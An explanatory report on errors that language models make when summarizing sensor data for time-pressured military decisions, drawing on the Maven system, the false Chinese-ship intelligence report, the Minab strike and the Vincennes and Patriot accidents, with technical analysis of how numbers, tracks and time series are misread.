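# Errors of language models that summarize sensor data under time pressure in defense operations

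## What are these systems and where are they used?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text in response to an input. Armed forces now connect these models to software that collects data from radars, cameras, radio receivers and similar sensors. The model writes a short summary of the data, which an analyst, watch officer or commander uses to decide what to do. Because a human makes the decision, the military classifies this software as a decision-support system. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. There is little public evidence about language models on live sensor feeds, and most of it comes from officials' speeches, vendors' demonstrations and press reports with unnamed sources.

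### From sensor to reader

Most of the path from sensor to reader involves no language model. When a boat approaches a harbor, a coastal radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. The delay gives the boat's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. A detection algorithm then compares each echo with a threshold. Engineers can lower the threshold to avoid missing small boats, but then echoes from waves and birds get through. For cameras, a computer-vision model marks objects in the picture and gives each a label and a score. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, models of this kind label possible targets in live satellite and drone video, and each one appears in a yellow box on the user's screen.

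A tracking algorithm joins the detections over time into a track, a numbered record of one object's position, speed and course. It predicts where the boat should be at the next sweep, looks for an echo nearby and corrects its estimate. A boat moving at 12 knots covers 0.2 nautical miles a minute, so an echo that far along its course after one minute fits the prediction, while an echo two miles away probably belongs to something else.

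Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose a radar measures a boat's distance as 7.0 miles, with a typical error of 0.1 miles, and a drone measures it as 7.3 miles, with a typical error of 0.2 miles. The radar reading gets four times the weight, and the estimate is (4 × 7.0 + 7.3) / 5 = 7.06 miles. The calculation is valid only if the two sensors' errors are independent.

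The system then stores the fused track as a row in a database, and people or programs send text messages about it. Software gathers the rows and messages about an area, adds an instruction such as "summarize the last ten minutes", and passes everything to the language model. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) note in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* that recordings and other non-text material must first be converted to text. Many current models, however, accept images or sound directly, in which case they take over part of the detector's work.

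Public accounts of Maven fit this order. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the program, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them across time. In March 2026 Palantir, Maven's main contractor, described loading detections from drone sensors into an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software), which then generated recommendations. Both accounts describe what the software can do, but neither documents how a staff used it in an operation.

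### An invented example: eight reports on one boat

The reports in this table are invented. They reach a watch officer at a naval harbor between 14:00 and 14:06 and may all concern the same unidentified boat. Distances are in nautical miles east of the harbor, and a course of 270° leads straight to it.

| No. | Arrived | Observed | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | 14:00 | Ship transponder | Fishing vessel, 8.0 miles out, course 270°, 12 knots |
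| 2 | 14:01 | 14:01 | Drone camera | Open boat, two people, long object on deck; image label "weapon", score 0.40 |
| 3 | 14:02 | 14:02 | Ship transponder | Fishing vessel, 7.6 miles out, course 270°, 12 knots |
| 4 | 14:04 | 14:04 | Coastal radar | Track 417: 7.0 miles out, course 270°, 24 knots |
| 5 | 14:04 | 14:04 | Text message from the coastal station, drawn from track 417 | Fast boat inbound to harbor |
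| 6 | 14:05 | 14:05 | Transponder receiver | No signal from the fishing vessel since 14:02 |
| 7 | 14:05 | 14:01 | Radio intercept | Unidentified voice, in translation: "Nearly there, get ready" |
| 8 | 14:06 | 14:06 | Drone camera | Boat has turned to course 330°, no longer toward the harbor; deck not visible |

Reports 4 and 5 both rest on radar track 417, so they are not independent sources. Report 7 was four minutes old when it arrived. At 14:01 the boat was still moving at 12 knots and its transponder, the device that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, was still working. The transponder's later silence could mean that the crew switched it off, that it failed, or that the receiver lost the signal. The 0.40 in report 2 is a score from an image program, and it amounts to a 40 percent chance only if someone has compared such scores with past cases. At 14:06 the officer has no ground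 truth, meaning an independent record of what the boat is.

### What the language model does, and what can go wrong

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the input, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, first until it predicts a large body of existing text well, then until its answers satisfy human raters or pass automatic checks. The model produces fluent sentences even when the input contains little information. No step in this process compares the finished sentences with the sensor data, such as a radar track. Developers can add such a step, but it takes time.

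Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same input can produce different summaries. Johansson and Riihonen saw similar inconsistency when they asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarize. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got a different list for no apparent reason, which they consider a major concern for any military use. Copilot also summarized a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report well. These results are weak evidence either way, because Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and the trial involved no sensor feed or deadline.

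Suppose a model turns the eight reports into this summary, which reads well although much of it is wrong: "Armed boat closing on harbor at 24 knots, confirmed by two sources. Crew radioed 'get ready' after switching off transponder."

A hallucination is a statement in the summary that its inputs do not support. "Armed" is one because its only basis is an image label with a score of 0.40. "Confirmed by two sources" is another because both reports come from the same radar track. The second sentence puts the events in the wrong order, since the intercept dates from 14:01 and the transponder was still transmitting at 14:02. It also attributes the voice to the crew and the silence to a deliberate act, but the reports establish neither.

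An omission is a fact in the inputs that the reader needed but the summary left out. In this example, the summary left out the turn at 14:06. An officer who knew about the turn might wait another minute.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are true. A system that attaches "80 percent" to a hundred statements is well calibrated if about eighty are true and overconfident if only sixty are. The invented summary gives no confidence figure, and most readers will take its unqualified wording to mean near certainty.

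Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong output, as when an officer orders a warning shot because the summary wrongly says "armed". It can also lead them to miss what the machine did not flag, as when an officer never looks at the drone picture because the summary mentions no turn. The opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment.

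*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark tests what a model has retained from training, but a summarizer is given the facts in its input, so these rates do not apply to it.

### Why armed forces want the summaries

Military staffs collect more sensor data than they can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage went unreviewed. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to deal with this excess video. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the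 retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, has said that before tools like Maven, his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Advocates also cite gains in speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. It used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks (reported in Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

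The other reason is rivalry. Pentagon leaders believe that an opponent whose staff understands a situation sooner can act first, and that a careful picture is worth little if it arrives late. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," the research undersecretary, Emil Michael, said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. (An executive order renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War in 2025, but Congress has not changed the legal name.) The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

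There is a strong case that these systems relieve overload but a much weaker one that they maintain quality, because the published figures cover hours, people and targets but not how often the output was right. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. RUSI, a London defense institute, warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that as these tools become routine, forces risk giving up human consideration to gain speed.

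### What is in use in late 2026

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office describes Maven as a platform "built to analyze and fuse sensor data for real-time object detection", and it puts many feeds on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and CSIS heard from industry that the number has since grown significantly. Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

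Language models are a later addition to Maven. Maven Threads lets users run analyses on documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organization's own information. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

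GenAI.mil is a separate system, a portal to commercial chatbots for the department's three million service members, civilians and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, and all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official's figure of 1.7 million people who have used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. Graham reports another official figure from the same week, more than two million users in one week, which is hard to reconcile with the first. People mostly use the portal for office work. It matters to operations because the department plans to put the same class of models on its secret and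 top-secret networks, and because staff carry habits from office work into other settings. One official told DefenseScoop, a trade news site, that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is behind both systems. It set up seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, which the Department of War describes as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for testing. But Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations.

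Less is documented about use outside the United States. NATO allies also use Maven, and a NATO research group is studying military applications of language models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that in November 2026 the German company Helsing launched Clarity, a European rival to Maven that runs hundreds of military AI agents on customers' own servers. The launch does not show that any force relies on Clarity yet.

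### Claude, the Iran war and the change of suppliers

For its first years, the language layer in Maven ran only on Claude, a model from Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on US classified networks. Officials have confirmed parts of Claude's role in the war with Iran. In March 2026, Stanley spoke of Anthropic products then in use in US operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That month he also described how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one operating picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He later said Maven had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. These statements do not confirm that Claude summarized sensor data for any particular strike.

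Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Washington Post sources who said Claude was inside Maven while the platform was providing real-time targeting and target prioritization. Drawing on the Post, Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Sankar rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model can rank a list from which people then choose. Outsiders cannot judge how much those people relied on the ranking.

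The system no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On September 10, 2026, Michael told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the whole migration of classified workloads was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. On October 11, Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

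The legal dispute is unresolved. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. In a separate case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

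The change of supplier matters more to the study of errors than the lawsuit does. Sankar says that users who build applications on the department's systems now choose their own model, so two summaries of the same boat could come from different models with different weaknesses. Michael reports that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok much faster than either. These are impressions of convenience and speed, and he gave no accuracy figures.

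The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this activity produced in the Iran conflict. The public record also lacks the instructions staff gave the models, the share of summaries they checked against the underlying data, and any error rate for Claude or its successors in Maven. It does not show whether a language model's summary contributed to the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

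## What has gone wrong in real operations?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The report was wrong, and its central claim had come from a chatbot. This is the clearest public case of a language model's error reaching a military operation. The missile strike on a school in Minab on the war's first day was caused mainly by an outdated target database, according to reports so far, though many people blame AI. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Neither disaster involved a language model, but both are useful here because official investigators published findings on what the machines had shown and how the crews interpreted it.

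### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. A special operations analyst had intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest (its cargo list) and asked a chatbot about it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted transmissions. Its answer was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

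Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints long passages of CNN's article, including which sources made which claims. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and a third person, said military planes were in the air. Just before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

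Someone could have caught the error at several earlier points. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts, but according to Torres's retelling of CNN's story in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (2026), the analyst sent the report out without further verification. The second use of AI offered no protection, because a program that puts a finding into report format doesn't check the finding. It may even have made matters worse. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and readers expect an analyst to have weighed the sources behind such a product.

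If a second analyst reviewed the report before release, that review failed too. The report evidently carried no clear notice of AI's role, since the officials who finally looked closely had to discover that role themselves. The staff who planned the boarding had aircraft in the air before anyone traced the claim about the cargo to its source. CNN found that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

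CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. By Torres's account it also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the intercepts, so at least three explanations remain open:

- The chatbot may have hallucinated the cargo.
- It may have misread an ambiguous entry. Vacuum pumps, for example, have uses in food factories and in uranium enrichment.
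- It may have accurately repeated a false claim from an open source.

Comparing the report with its inputs would expose a hallucination. An ambiguous entry needs a specialist in nuclear trade to interpret it. Neither check would catch a false source, so somebody would also have to question the source.

This account comes only from CNN. The many other articles about the ship retell CNN's, so they do not independently confirm it, just as reports 4 and 5 in the boat example both come from one radar track. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The phrase "entirely false" comes from a single source, and outsiders cannot check it while the cargo is unknown.

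The case is also only a partial example of summarizing sensor data. Intercepts come from sensors, but a manifest is a document, and the public accounts mention no live radar or video feed. They also mention no deadline for the analyst, so haste is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

Nobody knows how often this happens. According to CNN's sources, as cited by Torres, hallucinations have not been isolated incidents in the intelligence community since these tools spread, and younger analysts tend to rely on the tools uncritically. The sources gave no count. Errors that nobody catches go unreported or are reported as something else.

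### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165.

The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that it was fenced off from the base at some time between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby were gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field covered part of the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labeled the building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the strike was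 probably due to an intelligence error about the location.

At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

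The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a commercial satellite picture from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026 relayed in a partisan newsletter (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). If both dates are right, old pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 should have shown a school. The staff probably either did not examine the imagery closely or gave more weight to the label in the database.

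The account so far does not involve a language model. The argument for blaming AI comes from officials cited by Bloomberg who took part in an internal Pentagon review. As Erfan retells it, they named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

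EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Claude was only one part of Maven, so this still does not implicate a language model. The school may have been on the first-day target list that Claude reportedly helped to produce, but no public evidence shows that a language model misdescribed the building or made a correct record wrong. A model that made no mistakes of its own could have recommended the same site based on the existing record.

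The Pentagon has published no findings that would settle the matter. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April that Central Command then held back, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers publicly demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The inquiry remained unpublished on October 23, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but this legal finding does not establish what the software did.

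### Why a faithful summary can still be wrong

The building in Minab had become a school, but its database record did not reflect the change. If a language model had used that record to describe the building as a naval facility and military target, its summary would have been false even though it matched the input and so contained no hallucination. A reviewer who compared the summary with the record would have approved it.

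A summary is faithful if its inputs support it, and accurate if it matches the world. A faithful summary can therefore be inaccurate if its inputs are out of date. In the boat example, a model that had only reports 1 and 3 could faithfully write at 14:06 that a fishing vessel was heading for the harbor at 12 knots. If all eight reports concern one boat, the boat had doubled its speed and turned away by then. Adding "as of 14:02" to the summary would show the officer that the information was four minutes old.

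At Minab, the useful information to add would have been the record's age and the analyst's 2019 note. A model could have supplied the age if the record included a date, but it could have used the note only if someone had connected it to the tool that held the note. Such gaps are more dangerous when there are many targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If one record in a hundred were out of date (a hypothetical rate), about ten of those targets would be wrong, however good the summaries were.

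There is no agreement on who should have caught the stale record. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Some staff had apparently counted on a check that Palantir did not consider its job. After the strike, however, Palantir gave Maven a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people missed. US doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder found it unclear whether Central Command had taken this step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

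Futurism relays that other officials called the strike "human error" regardless of how the target was selected. The law professor Crootof (2026) groups it with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Both happened before US forces had language models to help with targeting, so such mistakes can happen without them.

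*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' counterargument that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but the people behind them may be unable to keep up with their pace. Both explanations could be true. An old kind of data error may have led to the strike because faster targeting left less time to find it. The evidence for the data error is stronger because several newspapers traced it through satellite pictures and databases, whereas the claim about pace depends largely on a review that the Pentagon has not released.

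### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong account

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that turns radar detections into tracks and displays them. Human operators summarized the data, reading numbers from their screens and calling them out over a voice circuit to the officers around the captain, Will Rogers.

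Aegis also recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), could therefore compare the crew's account with the tapes. The two differed on almost every important point about the last minutes of the flight.

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
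| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 455 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the type that airliners use |

The confusion probably began with the transponder. Fogarty thought it most likely that an operator had left the interrogating device set on the airport at Bandar Abbas, which civil and military aircraft shared. The device could then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground after the airliner had left. After the "F-14" label had spread through the control room, another operator reported a descent that does not appear on the tapes. Fogarty attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious fitting of evidence to an expected story. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning.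 Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small panel and compare successive values to tell a climb from a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens when he endorsed the investigation. Later analysts suggested that a reused track number also caused confusion. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so an operator who asked about the old number could have received accurate data for the wrong aircraft.

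On the Vincennes, the sensors and tracking software worked, but the commander still received a false picture. The ship would have passed a trial that scored only the accuracy of its radar tracks. A modern system that gave its readers a false summary could also pass if testers scored only its detectors. The investigators also relied on the tapes. The equivalent for a language model would be a log of every input, instruction and output, and the public has no such log for the Chinese ship.

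The comparison is limited because a language model does not feel the stress that Fogarty described, and one that copied the altitude values correctly might have reported a climb. But a model can confuse track numbers, and an early label such as "F-14" may influence what it writes about later data. Only experiments on models can show whether that happens and how often.

### The Patriot shootdowns: a wrong label

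Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them, mostly by how they move. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22–23, and both crew members died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, and its pilot died. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

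The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered missiles of this type from around the world, not only the threat in Iraq. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the equipment on board had lost power. The battery's crew could not easily consult the wider air picture because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about one minute, and they fired in what they took to be self-defense. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it continued on its path.

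A US Defense Science Board task force examined the wider pattern in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which made sense for defense against a heavy missile attack. But Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. The task force estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft. At a rate of one fatal error per 500,000 encounters, one million encounters would produce two shootdowns. The task force also found that people tended to assume the systems were sharing data when often they were not. The 2019 note about Minab shows the same weakness 16 years after the Patriot shootdowns.

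The word "missile" on a Patriot screen resembles "armed boat" in the invented summary in section one. In both cases, the crew sees a conclusion without the evidence against it and may not have time to check it. Patriot applied fixed criteria, so investigators could establish which of them the Tornado had met, but there is no comparable list for a language model. The Patriot cases therefore provide evidence about crews who receive a confident label, but not about how often a language model would produce a false one.

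Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that an organization's doctrine and training, as well as its technology, influence automation bias. In their account, the Army relied more on Patriot's automatic functions, while the Navy kept its crews more closely involved in what Aegis did. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of accidents. Ships and desert batteries also face different traffic and threats.

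The Vincennes, an Aegis ship, complicates the lesson because its crew erred by departing from correct machine data, while those who shot down the Tornado erred by accepting an incorrect machine classification. An instruction to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

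## How do language models misread sensor data?

A language model can get a fact wrong before it starts summarizing, because it first has to convert numbers, times and pictures into tokens. The best models of late 2026 seldom fail at arithmetic or at reading printed text, but they still misjudge positions, directions and counts in images, especially aerial images. This evidence comes almost entirely from civilian benchmarks without live feeds or deadlines. The one recent military study that reports scores tested models on a manual rather than sensor data.

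### How numbers become tokens

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens based on common character patterns, regardless of the quantities they represent. It may split the latitude 27.1832 into "27", ".", "183" and "2". The model has to infer each digit's value from its place, because the final "2" means 0.0002 degrees here but the same token means two in "2 people". An error in the second decimal place shifts an object's reported position at least 0.6 nautical miles north or south.

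Tokenizers can also split times in the wrong places. Military messages often write the day and time together, so that 051406Z means 14:06 UTC on the fifth of the month. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes, as several common ones do, splits this into "051", "406" and "Z", and neither number is the day, the hour or the minute.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), a paper on motion sensors, cites earlier research that models lose the continuous scale of numbers in this way. It argues that a reading such as 0.2801 may already have lost its meaning at this stage. This argument is too strong for current models, which can usually reassemble a number if they reason step by step before answering, though that takes time.

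### How tracks, time series, maps and video reach the model

A language model usually receives a track table as text, with one row per track. The column headings appear once at the top, so the model has to match each number to its heading and track by position.

A language model can receive a time series, such as one boat's speed every few seconds, as text, through a separate encoder, or as a line plot. *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. Text keeps the exact values. An encoder, a small neural network that turns the series into a form the language model can use, often rescales each series first and supplies the original scale only as a side note. A line plot keeps the scale on its axes, but the model must read the values off a picture.

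Rescaling can make very different events look alike. If a program rescales each series to run from 0 to 1, a boat's speeds of 12, 12 and 24 knots become 0, 0 and 1. So do another boat's speeds of 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1 knots, although the first boat doubled its speed and the second boat's change may be only measurement error.

Zisling and colleagues gave a model a line plot and a rescaled picture that brings out repeating patterns. Its accuracy on TSRBench, a set of questions about time series, rose from 45.2 percent with the plot alone to 53.2 percent with both. GPT-5, a much larger model that received text and a plot, scored 55.6 percent. Both models still got almost half the questions wrong.

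A language model can receive map data as a picture, as a list of coordinates, or through a geographic program that it can query for facts such as the distance between two points. With coordinates, the model must work out every spatial relation itself. The program calculates correctly, provided the model enters the right two points.

For video, software typically selects some of the frames. An image encoder then cuts each frame into small squares and converts them to tokens. In one of the encoders Zisling and colleagues used, a token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a single token could represent an entire boat 30 pixels long. If the software passes on one frame every 30 seconds, the model also has to infer what happened in between.

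### Track numbers, units and clocks

When a model writes about track 417, it gives weight to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. A row for track 471 contains similar tokens in a similar position, so the model may attach its speed or course to the wrong track. There appears to be no published rate for this error in radar tables. The nearest evidence comes from *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could find a marked object again in another drone picture from the same sequence. The best general-purpose model chose correctly 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing.

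Unit errors arise because a number alone does not show its unit. In the boat example, the radar gives a speed of 24 knots at 14:04. If the model reads this as 24 kilometers per hour, it converts the speed to about 13 knots, which is close to the 12 knots in the transponder reports, and misses the boat's sudden acceleration.

A time-zone error could also hide the turn. Suppose the drone records UTC while the harbor uses local time, three hours ahead. Report 8, which contains the turn away from the harbor, would be stamped 11:06. A model that sorted the reports by clock time would place the turn about three hours before the first transponder report. The latest movement in its list would be a fast boat's approach straight toward the harbor.

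### Distance, bearing and course

A bearing is the direction in which an object lies, and a course is the direction in which it moves. Both are given in degrees from 0 to 360, and a model can confuse them. Suppose a boat is east of a harbor, on a bearing of 090°, and is moving west, on a course of 270°. A summary that swapped the two numbers would place the boat west of the harbor.

Interpreting the turn at 14:06 takes more calculation. At 24 knots the boat covers 0.4 miles a minute, so its distance from the harbor has fallen from 7.0 miles at 14:04 to about 6.2 miles. Its new course, 330°, is 60 degrees away from the direction of the harbor. If the boat holds that course, its closest distance to the harbor will be 6.2 × sin 60°, or 5.4 miles. It will reach that point after 6.2 × cos 60°, or 3.1 miles, in just under eight minutes.

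The distance keeps shrinking during those minutes, so a model that compared only successive distances could write "still closing on harbor". The statement would be correct about the distance but misleading, because the boat is going to pass more than five miles from the harbor.

### Trends in noise and facts in long inputs

Radar measurements vary a little even when an object moves steadily. Readings of 24.0, 23.6 and 24.3 knots may all come from a boat moving at a constant speed, but a model can report that the boat slowed down and then accelerated. Its training text contains many similar descriptions, and the model may write one without checking whether the change exceeds the sensor's usual error.

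In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether four specialized systems used the time series they were given. They kept each question the same but shuffled the values, replaced them with noise, or removed the series. On pattern recognition, the system ChatTS scored 59.9 percent with the data and 59.2 percent without it. About 30 percent of its answers changed, so the data affected the output, but correct answers became wrong about as often as wrong answers became correct.

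For anomaly detection, the systems had to say whether a series was normal. ChatTS's score rose from 62.5 to 68.9 percent after the researchers shuffled the values. When given no series at all, it labeled every case anomalous, while the other three systems labeled every case normal. The systems' written explanations often contained claims the data did not support. These models are small, and two of them are built on language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Their scores therefore do not carry over to the much larger models in military use, but they show that a plausible account of a time series is poor evidence that the model used it.

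Step-by-step reasoning reduces misreadings. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) compares a model that reasons with a version that doesn't, and the version without reasoning often labels a normal time series as an anomaly. Reasoning raised scores in nine of 12 subject areas but lowered them in three.

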